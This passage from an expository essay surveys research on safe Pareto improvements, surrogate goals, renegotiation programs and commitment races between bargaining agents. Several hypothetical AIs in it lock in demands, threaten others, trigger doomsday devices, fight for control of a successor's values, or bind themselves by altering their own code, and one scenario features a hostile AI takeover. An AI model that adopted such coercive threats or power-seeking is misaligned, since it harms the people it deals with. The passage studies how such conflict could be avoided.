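- Participation independence: p is the strategy Alice would have chosen if Bob had not in fact joined the SPI.
- Foreknowledge independence: p is the strategy she would have chosen if she had believed, before setting her demands, that Bob would not join.

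DiGiovanni treats these as working definitions. They lead to different conclusions when Alice has to choose without knowing what Bob will do, because her demands can then depend only on whether she expects him to participate, not on whether he actually does.

DiGiovanni's example is an agent that demands 60 per cent of a resource whether or not its counterpart joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known the counterpart would stay out. The two AIs that can each lock in 60 per cent could easily behave this way. If each side would lose 100 in a war, an AI that sees a 10 per cent chance of the other locking in its demand will wait, and normally get half, when it expects the war to be real. It will demand 60 per cent when it expects an SPI to make the war harmless, and it makes that demand before it learns whether the other AI has joined. It therefore satisfies participation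 independence but violates foreknowledge independence.

If the other AI has not joined, the demand for 60 stands and the resulting war is real. By the first AI's own estimate, its plan to use an SPI has created a 10 per cent chance of a war that would not otherwise have happened. DiGiovanni sees avoiding this risk as an attraction of foreknowledge independence, because an AI that keeps the demands it would have made without an SPI can't make conflict more likely with those who refuse to use one.

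In the caravan game, the merchant who tells his caravan to resist without seeing the bandits' choice also satisfies only participation independence. He gives the same instruction whatever they do, but he would have told the caravan to give in if he had known they would come armed. If he can see their choice before he gives his instruction, he fails participation independence too, because he resists when they use the SPI and gives in when they don't. Bandits who have to commit first, where he can see it, therefore refuse to use the SPI.

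### Which of the two the order depends on

Under participation independence, Alice's demands are the same whether or not Bob joins, so joining can't weaken his bargaining position. Joining also makes any conflict less harmful to him. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that choose their conditional commitments independently of each other, so participation independence holds automatically. That condition, together with some assumptions about what agents expect from those who stay out, is enough to make each agent prefer to join.

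If Bob asks for nothing more, Alice has little reason to adopt her surrogate goal first. She can adopt it and commit to refusing all threats at the same time. She then satisfies participation independence, because she will refuse whatever Bob threatens, and he still slightly prefers to threaten the sphere.

However, she fails foreknowledge independence if she would have paid Bob had she known that he would keep threatening her original goals. If Bob insists on this test, he rejects the package. DiGiovanni therefore finds it more likely that surrogate goals must come first if foreknowledge independence is required.

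Even then, the right order is neither necessary nor sufficient for passing the test. If Alice committed to refusing before she had heard of surrogate goals, they didn't influence her toughness, so she passes even though the steps are in the wrong order. But she fails if she adopts the goal first after spending the previous year looking for the most stubborn lawyer in the country because she expected to adopt it. The right order restrains her later demands, but it doesn't show that her earlier choices were independent of the goal.

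Whether Bob should insist on foreknowledge independence is unsettled. DiGiovanni reports that some researchers consider it important but that the precise argument for it is less clear. Insisting can help Bob only if it affects what Alice does earlier. If a caravan will resist anyway, bringing weapons only makes the bandits lose 2 instead of 1. But if the bandits are known to come unarmed only to merchants who keep the stronger promise, they would get 4 from merchants who made it. They would get 3 by always coming armed, and would lose 1 by coming unarmed to everyone.

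Such a policy also requires evidence that may not exist. Bob can check participation independence by reading Alice's program and seeing how it responds to each thing he might do. To check foreknowledge independence, he would need to know why she chose that program and what she would have chosen under a belief she never held. If Bob needs this assurance, a developer who wants an AI's surrogate goal to work would have to account for the choices that shaped how hard the AI bargains, starting from when the developer first planned to give it that goal.

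## Conditional packages adopted together

Bob had reason to reject Alice's package of a surrogate goal and a commitment to refuse, because the commitment took away what he could gain by threatening the sphere. Two agents can avoid this problem with a package that leaves each side's demands unchanged and takes effect only if both adopt it, so that neither gives anything up unless the other does too.

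### The Demand Game

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that turns out to contain oil. Each decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without. Aliceland chooses the row, and its payoff comes first.

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
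|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Refrain, army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Demand, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each loses 3.

Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative. Instead of simply telling the representatives to do their best for their country, the parliaments could give instructions with three parts:

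1. Raise no army.
2. Treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, at −3 instead of 1.
3. Follow the first two instructions only if the other representative has matching ones.

The parliaments could enforce the second part by paying their representatives according to this table:

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Refrain | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same numbers as in the armed part of the original game, so the representatives face the same choice as before. But if both demand the desert, there is no war and each country really gets 1.

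The countries need to adopt all three parts at once, because the parts don't work separately. If the countries only disarmed, each would do better by demanding the desert whatever the other did, so both would demand it and get 1. That is worse for a country whose representative would have won the desert and gained 2. If the countries only changed how the representatives valued an unarmed clash, both would still arm. If Aliceland followed the first two instructions unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and gain 5 while Aliceland lost 5.

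The instructions must also specify what each representative does if the other side's instructions don't match. Suppose that in that case each representative must raise an army and demand the desert. A country that gives different instructions then gets at most 0, and every outcome of the unarmed game gives it at least 0, so neither country can gain by deviating. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that players can support any safe Pareto improvement (SPI) in this way if they use programs that read each other. They assume that the original game guarantees each player at least the payoff that the others could hold it down to.

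### The formal definition

As before, Γ is the original game, Γˢ the changed one and Π the representatives' way of playing. Γˢ has to be a subset game of Γ, which keeps only some of the actions but may give the representatives different payoffs. It is an SPI on Γ if, for every player,

u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

Here u denotes the original players' payoffs, so an unarmed clash in the Demand Game counts as 1, even though the representatives treat it as −3.

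The original players don't need to know Π or give probabilities for what it will produce. They only need to make two assumptions about how their representatives play related games:

- The representatives never choose an action that is strictly worse than another whatever the other side does, and removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
- The representatives play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by renaming actions and rescaling payoffs, which means multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant.

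Under the first assumption, the representatives play the Demand Game as if only the armed actions existed. Under the second, a representative who would have demanded the desert with an army will demand it without one. Three of the four possible outcomes keep their payoffs, and the fourth, war, becomes an outcome that is 4 units better for each country.

### Why nobody has to predict the outcome

The armed part of the Demand Game has three equilibria. In two of them, one side demands the desert and the other gives way. In the third, each demands it with probability 1/4, so war breaks out one time in 16 and each country gets 0.75 on average. The SPI raises this average to 1. If both representatives are sure that the other will back down, they clash, and the SPI raises each country's payoff from −3 to 1. If one side would have given way anyway, the SPI changes nothing.

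The parliaments can therefore agree to the SPI even if they disagree about what will happen. They would find it harder to agree on a compromise that gave each country 1. If Aliceland's parliament expected its representative to win the desert, it would reject the compromise, because it would expect to get 2 without it.

Guaranteeing that nobody loses can rule out deals that every player expects to gain from. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's games, the representatives might be equally likely to reach payoffs of (4, 0) or (0, 4). Each player's expected payoff is then 2, so both would accept an outcome that gives them 3 each. But no SPI can give them that, because the player who would have received 4 would get less. Players who trust their probabilities and agree on them can do better than an SPI.

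Both assumptions about the representatives can fail. Schelling showed that people often use labels and context to coordinate, and a representative might treat an unarmed quarrel less seriously than a war even if the pay is the same. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the description of the game should include any context that matters. They also acknowledge that, in most games, the first assumption holds only if the representatives can't make further commitments or delegate again. If Alice, who represents Aliceland, could visibly bind herself to a demand before Bob chose his, the race to commit first would start again between the representatives.

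### A renegotiation program line by line

Agents that can write conditional commitments may still clash. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants arranging a meeting. The first assistant's employer values slot 1 at 3 and slot 2 at 1, and the second's values them the other way round. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each employer, and failing to agree is worth 0. An assistant can submit a program that proposes its employer's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never gives way. If each assistant thinks the other is likely enough to submit this program, each submits one that never gives way, and the meeting doesn't take place.

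A renegotiation program adds a second stage. It contains the program that the agent would otherwise have used, along with a rule that replaces bad outcomes with ones that are at least as good for both sides. It works as follows:

1. Read the other side's program and check whether it is also a renegotiation program.
2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two original programs played each other.
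3. Apply both sides' replacement rules to that outcome.
4. If the rules give the same replacement, carry out one's own part of it.
5. If they give different replacements, carry out one's own part of the original outcome.
6. If the other side's program is not a renegotiation program, run the original program against it.

In the meeting example, both assistants could use a rule that schedules the meeting for slot 3 whenever they fail to agree. Each would still ask for its own favourite slot, but the employers would end up meeting in slot 3, which is worth 1 to each of them.

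DiGiovanni describes a case with higher stakes, in which two AIs, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor. A's original program demands a 50 per cent share whatever happens. B's original program demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130 per cent, so B triggers the device.

Suppose both AIs turn their programs into renegotiation programs, with a rule that replaces the doomsday device with an attempt by each side to take over without one. Each program detects that the other can renegotiate and computes that the original programs would end in doomsday. Both rules give the same replacement, so the AIs fight for control without the device. If only one AI had made the change, its program would have stopped at the first check, and the device would still have gone off.

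A still demands 50 per cent and B still demands 80. The SPI makes their failure to agree less destructive, but it doesn't settle who is right or give either side a larger share. Participation independence matters because A would have a reason to stay out if B would have demanded only 60 per cent from an AI that couldn't renegotiate.

The replacement can be a lottery. Two countries that would otherwise go to war over a territory could hold one that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would have. They would have to agree on those chances, or at least on a way to simulate the war.

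### When each agent prefers to take part

Both sides do better if both renegotiate, but this doesn't prove that each will choose to. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an agent never loses by turning the program it would otherwise use into a renegotiation program. Suppose Alice is considering this change. There are three possibilities:

- Bob's program doesn't renegotiate. Alice's program then acts as it would have without the change.
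- Bob's program renegotiates, but its rule gives a different replacement. Both sides then carry out the original outcome.
- Both rules give the same replacement. Alice then does at least as well as she would have without it.

She therefore can't do worse by renegotiating, and she may do better. This shows only that she won't prefer to stay out, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

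The argument assumes that Alice and Bob choose their programs simultaneously and independently. Each program can respond to the other's code, but neither agent can see the other's program before writing its own. This rules out broadcasting a program early to influence the other side's choice. It also rules out commitments that depend on the beliefs or decision theory behind the other side's program, though DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs might be able to make such commitments.

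Alice must also believe that Bob won't punish her for being willing to renegotiate. If the two programs don't renegotiate, Bob's program must respond to hers exactly as it would have responded to her original program. Otherwise, Bob might demand 60 per cent from most agents but 80 per cent from anyone with a renegotiation program.

DiGiovanni argues that Alice can discourage this by offering a replacement only to agents that don't bargain harder against those who use SPIs. If Bob bargained harder, he would lose the milder outcome that made doing so seem safe. But Bob might base his demands on something as crude as whether she uses SPIs, because he fears that others could exploit a program that responded to finer details. He could then bargain harder against her even if he had opted out.

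The formal result requires Alice to be certain that taking part in renegotiation won't make Bob bargain harder, but she may still want to take part if the risk is small. Suppose renegotiation has a 5 per cent chance of saving her from a conflict, and avoiding the conflict would be worth 120 units to her. Her expected gain is 6 units. If she would lose 20 units when Bob bargains harder, she should take part as long as the chance of that is below 30 per cent.

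Finally, each agent must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to a different program. This rules out negotiators who can only say what they would have demanded. If A can't check B's program, it may suspect that B chose 80 per cent because A had offered to soften the conflict. Real agents may not be able to read each other's code this precisely, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave such cases to later work.

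### If one side moves first

DiGiovanni and colleagues also leave open what happens when one side chooses its program first. They note that the choice could reveal private information. For example, Bob might take Alice's willingness to renegotiate as a sign that conflict would hurt her badly, and raise his demand. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to depend on simultaneous choice, but says this needs more careful checking.

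Suppose Alice visibly commits to demanding 60 units out of 100. Bob accepts the remaining 40 because refusing would lead to a conflict in which each loses 100 units. If her program would instead replace the conflict with a contest worth 45 units to each on average, Bob can refuse her demand and expect 5 units more than he would get by conceding. Alice would then get 45 units on average instead of 60.

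She could avoid this by choosing a milder outcome that is still no better for Bob than conceding. If the replacement gave each of them 0, he would accept the 40 units and she would keep 60. If he had already made an incompatible commitment, the replacement would save each of them 100 units. A first mover therefore has to consider how the other side will react when choosing the replacement.

### Which improvement to choose

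Even agents that both want an SPI may disagree about which one to use, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the SPI selection problem. In their example, the Demand Game has another unarmed action, and Aliceland gets the desert peacefully if both representatives choose it. Aliceland would want the instructions to replace war with this outcome, while Bobbesia would prefer the SPI described earlier. If each insists on its favourite, they may still go to war.

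Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side demands, provided that no further safe improvement on it is possible. Even the less favourable SPI usually removes the worst outcome, so the player can still expect to benefit. But a player who does this gives up any influence over how the two sides share the gains.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each agent name a set of acceptable replacements instead of a single one. If the sets overlap, the agents use a rule to pick an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one agent without making another worse off. They have to use the same rule but have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can adjust their sets to get the same result under any rule.

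In the earlier example, two AIs can each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource. Suppose each loses 100 units if they clash. If they can divide the resource in any way, the worst efficient outcome for each AI is a payoff of 0, when the other gets everything. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of worst payoffs, (0, 0), the Pareto meet minimum.

To reach it, each AI adds to its set every outcome that gives the other exactly 0 and itself anything from 0 to 100. The sets then overlap at the outcome where both get 0, so the AIs no longer lose 100 each. The first AI can add these outcomes without giving up its best outcome. If the second AI's set also includes the outcome where the first gets all 100 units, that outcome is in the overlap too, and the rule picks it.

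Each AI's set has to depend on the other's. Suppose that without the addition, the sets would have overlapped only at an outcome that gave the first AI 20 units and the second −10. If the first AI added an outcome that gave both AIs 0, regardless of the other's set, the rule might choose that outcome, and the first AI would get 20 units less. Against this opponent, the first AI should add only outcomes that give it at least 20.

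DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that neither side needs to do worse than if it had conceded everything. This rules out catastrophic losses, but the AIs in the example could still end up with nothing when they had 100 units to divide. Several rounds of renegotiation may hardly improve this outcome. If each AI expects the other to accept almost any terms in the last round, each has reason to offer only a tiny improvement in every earlier round, and both may finish just above 0.

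DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with pointing out a flaw in the guarantee, too. The program offers the minimum to any agent that uses the same kind of program, even one that has responded by bargaining harder. An AI that no longer expects a clash to hurt it has less reason to hold back, as when a surrogate goal made war harmless. DiGiovanni thinks the program can avoid this problem by making its offer conditional on how the other side bargains, but says the fix still has to be checked formally.

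### Commitments that others can check afterwards

The Demand Game's solution requires each country to trust that the other's representative treats an unarmed clash as a war. This is hard to verify if the decision is made inside someone's head. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore study commitments that others can check by observing what the players do. Courts or the risk of a damaged reputation could enforce these commitments, and the original players could bargain for themselves.

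The simplest such commitment is a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, a contract lawyer negotiates with someone who has no legal training. The lawyer would gain by putting loopholes in the small print, so the other person insists on a simple contract, which makes the deal less valuable. If the lawyer credibly promises not to use loopholes, the other person can accept a more flexible contract without having to promise anything. The two still have to decide how much to demand, but for each combination of demands, both get 1 unit more than they would without the promise.

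Another method uses a "token game", in which players announce actions that have no effect by themselves. The players agree beforehand on what they will really do after each pair of announcements. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, two countries dispute a sea passage that melting ice has opened. By default, each claims only the disputed part, either by announcing the claim or by sending its navy.

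| | Announcement | Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| Navy | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Suppose each country expects to get 5 because it believes the other will back down. They can't agree on a compromise, because no plan gives both more than 3.5. They can still agree to play for these payoffs instead:

| | Token announcement | Token navy |
|---|---|---|
| Token announcement | 3.2, 3.2 | 2, 5 |
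| Token navy | 5, 2 | −4, −4 |

To calculate each new payoff, one multiplies the old payoff by 0.6 and adds 2. The games are therefore isomorphic, so the countries should make the same choices in both, and neither can end up worse off. The steps are as follows:

1. Both countries commit to what they will do after each pair of token choices.
2. Each secretly writes its token choice on a piece of paper.
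3. They reveal the papers at the same time.
4. If necessary, they use a shared random draw, such as a series of coin flips, to select their real actions.
5. They carry out those actions, and anyone can check whether they have kept the agreement.

For example, suppose the countries want one of them to get 5 on average and the other 2. One claims the whole passage with its navy and gets 8, while the other claims it by announcement and gets −1. They take these roles with probability 2/3 and swap them with probability 1/3. If both choose the token navy, they toss a coin to decide between a peaceful settlement and the original naval war. This reduces the average loss from 10 to 4, but the war can still happen.

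Token games can't replace every agreement between representatives. In the armed part of the Demand Game, if only one country demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither country can do better without the other doing worse, so a safe token game has to leave both payoffs unchanged, whichever country wins. But a token game that keeps the original choices has to rescale all of a player's payoffs in the same way. If 0 stays at 0 and 2 stays at 2, then −3 stays at −3, and the countries still go to war. Representatives can avoid the war because their payoffs don't have to match those of the countries they represent.

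The third method would solve the Demand Game if each country could credibly reveal what it would have done by default. The countries could then agree to replace war with an outcome worth 1 to each and leave everything else unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that when all players can credibly reveal their defaults, an SPI exists whenever a possible outcome of the original game can be improved for someone without hurting anyone else. They recognise that this is a strong requirement, but a player might meet it if they were going to follow a public figure's example or the advice in a forthcoming paper.

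The default must be fixed before the agreement can influence it. If Aliceland could still choose what to report, it would always say it would have demanded the desert, since this would give it 1 instead of 0 if Bobbesia had also demanded the desert, and 2 instead of 1 if Bobbesia had refrained. Bobbesia would do the same, so both would get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have won 2.

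A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), also uses token games to improve on a game in a way that doesn't depend on what the players expect. It points out that bargaining incentives might prevent players from revealing their true beliefs. A country that expects a stalemate may claim to expect victory to get a better compromise, but this wouldn't help it under an agreement that leaves both sides better off whatever they believe.

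### Finding safe improvements

Anyone using these methods must first find an SPI, which can be difficult even if one exists. Under the two assumptions used for the Demand Game, Oesterheld and Conitzer show that deciding whether representatives have a nontrivial SPI is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the games get larger. The difficulty depends on the type of commitment. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether players can improve a game by promising not to take some actions is also NP-complete, but they give an efficient method for token games with shared random draws.

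Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, study a more general problem, in which someone has to choose which of several games other people will play. This person may care about one player, all of them or something else. They don't know how the players will choose between equilibria, but have beliefs about how the players' choices in different games are related.

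For example, suppose there are three games. The second is the first without an action that nobody would choose. The third is the second with every payoff doubled and then increased by 4. The players should make corresponding choices in all three. If every outcome of the third game is better than the corresponding outcome of the first, it is safe to replace the first with the third, even if nobody ever plays the second.

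Other beliefs can support such a chain. Suppose two players each choose between a risky action and a cautious one, and do best if both take the risk. If a change in the payoffs only makes the risky action more attractive to each player, players who would have taken the risk before should still take it, but we can't tell what players who would have been cautious will do now.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that combining such beliefs step by step can miss some safe improvements, and that finding them all is hard in general. But the step-by-step method finds them all efficiently if the beliefs are "max-closed", meaning that one can rank each game's outcomes so that whenever two outcomes of one game correspond to two outcomes of another, the higher-ranked outcomes of the two pairs also correspond to each other. The beliefs about dominated actions, isomorphic games and risky actions all satisfy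 this condition, so with a finite list of games and beliefs of these kinds, one can efficiently check whether it is safe to replace one game with another.

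## When opponents predict each other: order in reasoning

Renegotiation programs assume that Alice and Bob choose without seeing each other's choices. If Bob can predict Alice's decision, he can adapt to it before she makes it. The timing of their decisions then no longer shows who has to adjust to whom, and it is unclear what it means for Alice to adopt her surrogate goal "first".

### Logical order

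Suppose Alice has a program that will answer Bob's demand on Friday. On Monday, Bob runs a copy of the program and finds that it will refuse, so he leaves her alone. If he had found that it would pay, he would have bound himself to his threat. Alice's program acts four days after Bob, but his decision depended on its answer. Her decision therefore comes first in the logical order, the order in which agents' decisions depend on one another through prediction.

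Suppose Alice can commit on Monday to not paying Bob, who won't make his threat until Friday. Before deciding, she studies his program and finds that it carries out threats even against people who have committed to refusing. She doesn't commit, and on Friday she pays. Although Bob acts later, his policy comes first in the logical order because her decision depended on it.

If neither policy depends on the other, neither comes first in the order of reasoning. If Alice always refuses and Bob always carries out his threat, they will clash no matter who committed first. If each tries to run the other's program before deciding, they may never decide, because his program runs hers, which runs his, and so on.

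### The baron and the countess

*The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) presents a model by Yudkowsky in which the threatener acts last but comes first in the logical order. A baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him 10 units. If the affair comes out, each of them loses 100. The baron chooses among four tactics, each of which specifies what he will do if she pays and what he will do if she doesn't.

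| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't | Her best reply | Baron, countess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveals | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveals | Reveals | Don't pay | −100, −100 |
| Not a word | Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | Don't pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | Keeps quiet | Reveals | Pay | 10, −10 |

The baron considers each tactic, works out how the countess would reply, and picks blackmail. She takes his tactic as a fixed fact and pays. He doesn't have to reveal anything until after she has answered, but her answer depends on what she predicts he will do. Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". The harm that the revelation would do to the baron makes no difference, because he never has to carry out his threat if she pays. He could promise to burn down his own palace as well.

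Two agents can't both hold this position over each other, because each would have to treat the other's tactic as fixed while also choosing its own based on how the other would respond. But a third agent can hold it over the baron. If the countess's brother credibly promises to shoot anyone who blackmails her, the baron has to take that promise as given, so he doesn't blackmail her.

The model doesn't explain why the countess should accept the lower position. In the discussion of *The Blackmail Equation*, one reader asks why she couldn't already have committed never to pay. Another answers that whoever commits first wins, so her commitment is worthless if she makes it after his. A third objects that neither commits first, because an agent's source code already determines how it would respond to every threat, and the agent can only discover or reveal this later.

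### Commitment races

If agents gain by coming first in the logical order, they have a reason to hurry. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this affects "consequentialists", agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and don't care how their options arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. Unless it has enough of a reputation to protect, it will also give in to a credible threat, even if the threatener made the commitment purely to exploit it.

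Kokotajlo stresses that "first" and "later" here refer to each agent's own timeline of learning about the others, not to clock time. At any point on that timeline, an agent's decision yields to the commitments it has already learned about. Learning about Bob can therefore hurt Alice. If she learns that he has made a commitment, she will pay, so she may want to commit to refusing before she finds out.

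Early commitments tend to be bad ones because agents race to make them. An agent normally has good reason to think before it does something irreversible, but in a race it may learn while still thinking that someone else has already committed. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop and take the larger share of a growing sum. Both would do better to let the sum grow, but each wants to stop just before the other does, so backward induction leads them to stop at once. Similarly, agents would do better if they all learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

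In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve early on to resist and severely punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, they go to war.

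The two standards can differ a good deal. Suppose the AIs have to divide 100 units of a resource, and the second AI has no use for more than 50. An even split gives the largest product of gains, 50 × 50 = 2,500, so the Nash solution is 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI two-thirds of its maximum, which is 66.7 out of 100 for the first and 33.3 out of 50 for the second. If the first AI holds to Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second to Nash, each regards its own demand as fair and the other's as bullying, and their demands total 116.7 units.

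Kokotajlo argues that AIs might make costly threats more often than people, who make them fairly rarely. An AI could bind itself just by altering its code, whereas most people can't commit themselves to lifelong revenge at will. Some AIs may also be harder to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet others who would exploit a reputation for weakness. And even people fight ruinous conflicts, especially where nobody can enforce rules. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on them.

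### Why the date matters to some agents

How much an agent gains by rushing depends on its decision theory, its rule for turning beliefs and goals into choices. A causal decision theorist picks the act with the best effects. Once Bob has bound himself, refusing can't undo his commitment, so she pays. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes it as standard lore in decision theory that it is sometimes better to be irrational, and gives blackmail as an example. On this view, someone known to be too stubborn to pay may receive fewer threats, but refusing is still the wrong choice once they have received one.

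A causal decision theorist can foresee this problem and replace her decision procedure with a new one, known as "Son-of-CDT" (CDT stands for causal decision theory). The new procedure refuses threats only where refusing could have good effects as judged from the moment of the change, so it protects her only against predictions made after that moment.

Suppose Alice makes the change on 1 June. Bob copies her program on 10 June, but another threatener, Carol, copied it in May. Alice builds her new procedure to refuse Bob, because his copy will contain the refusal and deter him. Nothing she does in June can alter Carol's copy, so she sees no benefit in refusing a threat based on that copy and leaves herself free to pay. If Carol's copy is good enough, she can run it forward and predict this exception, then bind herself to a threat and collect 4 units.

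The date of the change matters for such an agent, because each day's delay gives others another day to take copies that her new procedure won't protect her against. Her protection depends on when a threatener formed a prediction, which may be long before the threat.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

An updateless agent has no such cut-off date. It chooses the policy that looks best from its prior, meaning the beliefs it starts with before learning about its particular situation, and keeps to that policy whatever it learns. If refusing looks best from its prior, it will refuse Carol as well as Bob.

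Suppose Alice's prior is that 80 per cent of the threateners she might meet are responsive, meaning that they threaten only people they predict will pay. The other 20 per cent are stubborn, meaning that they threaten everyone and always follow through if refused. If her policy is to pay, she loses 4 whichever kind she meets. If her policy is to refuse, she loses nothing to responsive threateners, who leave her alone, and 10 to stubborn ones, so she loses 2 on average. She should therefore refuse, even though she would lose less by paying once she faces a stubborn threatener. If more than 40 per cent of threateners were stubborn, paying would be the better policy.

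In the same way, an updateless Alice could take sphere threats seriously without modifying herself. Baumann suggests this may be a cleaner way to think about surrogate goals because it avoids vague talk of changing a utility function, though it leads to the same conclusions.

The time at which an agent becomes updateless still matters. Kokotajlo argues that consequentialists have strong incentives to become updateless as soon as possible, because doing so is like making many commitments at once. It can also go wrong in many ways at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first hearing of the idea, and was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding.

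### Whether to ignore a commitment made to exploit you

The sharpest disagreement is over what Alice should do when she learns that Bob bound himself because he expected her to give in. In the discussion of *The Blackmail Equation*, where a baron blackmails a countess, Yudkowsky answers that the countess can decide not to pay, whatever the baron does. He argues that the model shows only that the baron can blackmail a countess built in a particular way. If the baron can't find a tactic that works on her, or his program never finishes running, it is up to him to deal with that. Yudkowsky proposes the rule "respond to offers, not to threats".

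One reader generalizes this into advice to act as if you had bound yourself earlier whenever you wish you had. If the baron can predict that the countess will follow this advice, he has no reason to bind himself, and she benefits as if she had actually made the commitment.

The advice is less attractive when the threatener would have acted the same way towards anyone. Another participant asks about blackmail by a "jumble of wires", which carries out its threat because of how it happens to work and never considered whether its target would pay, so refusing can't deter it. The countess could therefore make an exception for threateners that would have threatened even someone certain to refuse, as long as nobody made them that way to exploit the exception. With the prior above, Alice would then pay only the stubborn 20 per cent, and her average loss would fall from 2 to 0.8.

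One objection to this exception is that it covers every ordinary blackmailer. The reader who proposed it replies that ordinary blackmailers don't qualify, because they mostly avoid people who they know won't pay. But Alice has to be able to tell the difference, since Bob might bind himself and pose as a natural fanatic. A threat is worthwhile for Bob if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of success, so Alice can make the exception without encouraging him only if she detects this pretence at least 80 per cent of the time.

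In disputes over shares, an agent can similarly accept an unfair demand just rarely enough to make the demand unprofitable. Suppose the second AI in the bargaining example makes a final demand for 50, and the first thinks 33.3 would be fair. If the first AI accepts with a probability slightly below two-thirds, the second gets slightly less than 33.3 on average. It would have done better to ask for 33.3, which the first would always have accepted. If the two merely disagree about what is fair, they fail to reach a deal about a third of the time, which is much better than certain war.

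### How the race can return

These policies work on an opponent who predicts them and adapts. They do nothing to an opponent whose decision never depended on predicting them.

Suppose Bob is updateless too. His prior is that half of all targets will pay, so a policy of always following through brings him 1.5 on average. Alice's prior is the one above, so her policy is to refuse. They meet, read each other's programs and understand what will happen. Alice refuses and Bob carries out his threat, so she loses 10 and he loses 1. Neither backs down, because the other could have exploited an agent willing to back down.

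The agents who clashed in earlier examples couldn't see each other's commitments in time. Here they can see everything and still clash. Bob threatens even someone who refuses, but he chose that policy before he knew whom he would meet, and it was a good bet given his beliefs, so calling him irrational isn't much use. He can defend his policy with the same argument Alice uses for hers, that if he gave way to people who refuse, everyone would refuse.

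Updatelessness therefore moves the commitment race to the choice of prior. An agent that fixes its policy from very early beliefs may be badly wrong about which kinds of agents exist and what they want. If it learns more first, it may find out what others have committed to and adapt to those commitments. Real agents can't foresee everything that follows from their beliefs, so they learn even by thinking about game theory, and they have to decide when to stop.

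Those who expect updateless agents to escape races reply that such an agent never has to avoid information. It can keep thinking and improving its policy indefinitely, as long as it judges every policy by the same prior. If ordinary updating works best in some situations, its policy can include that. But this guarantees only that the policy is good according to that prior. Alice's and Bob's priors can still differ, and that difference caused the clash above.

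Agents might agree to reason from a common starting point, for example by choosing policies as if they didn't yet know whether they would be strong or weak. But they would all have to settle on the same starting point, and aggressive commitments might still seem worthwhile from there if the strong stood to gain enough. An agent could also study bargaining in general and put off thinking about particular opponents until it has adopted a sound policy. This helps if it can keep the two kinds of thinking separate, but it is hard to think about bargaining for long without imagining what someone like Bob would do.

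The incentive to race also depends on what agents expect of one another. Always following through is worthwhile for Bob only if he thinks more than 20 per cent of targets will pay. Many agents may have learned or inherited a habit of resisting exploitation, as people have. If Bob expects to meet mostly such agents, he does better not to bind himself. But his expectation has to be accurate when he chooses his policy, which may be before he has met any of them.

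### A proposed solution and its author's doubts

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs) would have no need to rush. In its opening scenario, a civilisation runs simulations of other histories and finds one in which a hostile AI has taken over. The AI threatens to simulate its observers one day and torture them unless they make paperclips for it. According to the proposal, before running any simulation, the observers should have committed never to give in and to do half as much harm in return. The AI would then have had nothing to gain by threatening them.

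On this account, an agent faces only two deadlines. It must commit before it reads anyone else's commitment, and before its own reasoning becomes too elaborate for others to simulate and learn what it decided. It can put off reading others' commitments for as long as it likes, so it has time to choose carefully.

Both sides may still choose incompatible demands, so the proposal includes a graded punishment. Suppose that each side claims 51 per cent of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. If x is what each ends up with,

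x = 49 − ½(51 − x), which gives x = 47.

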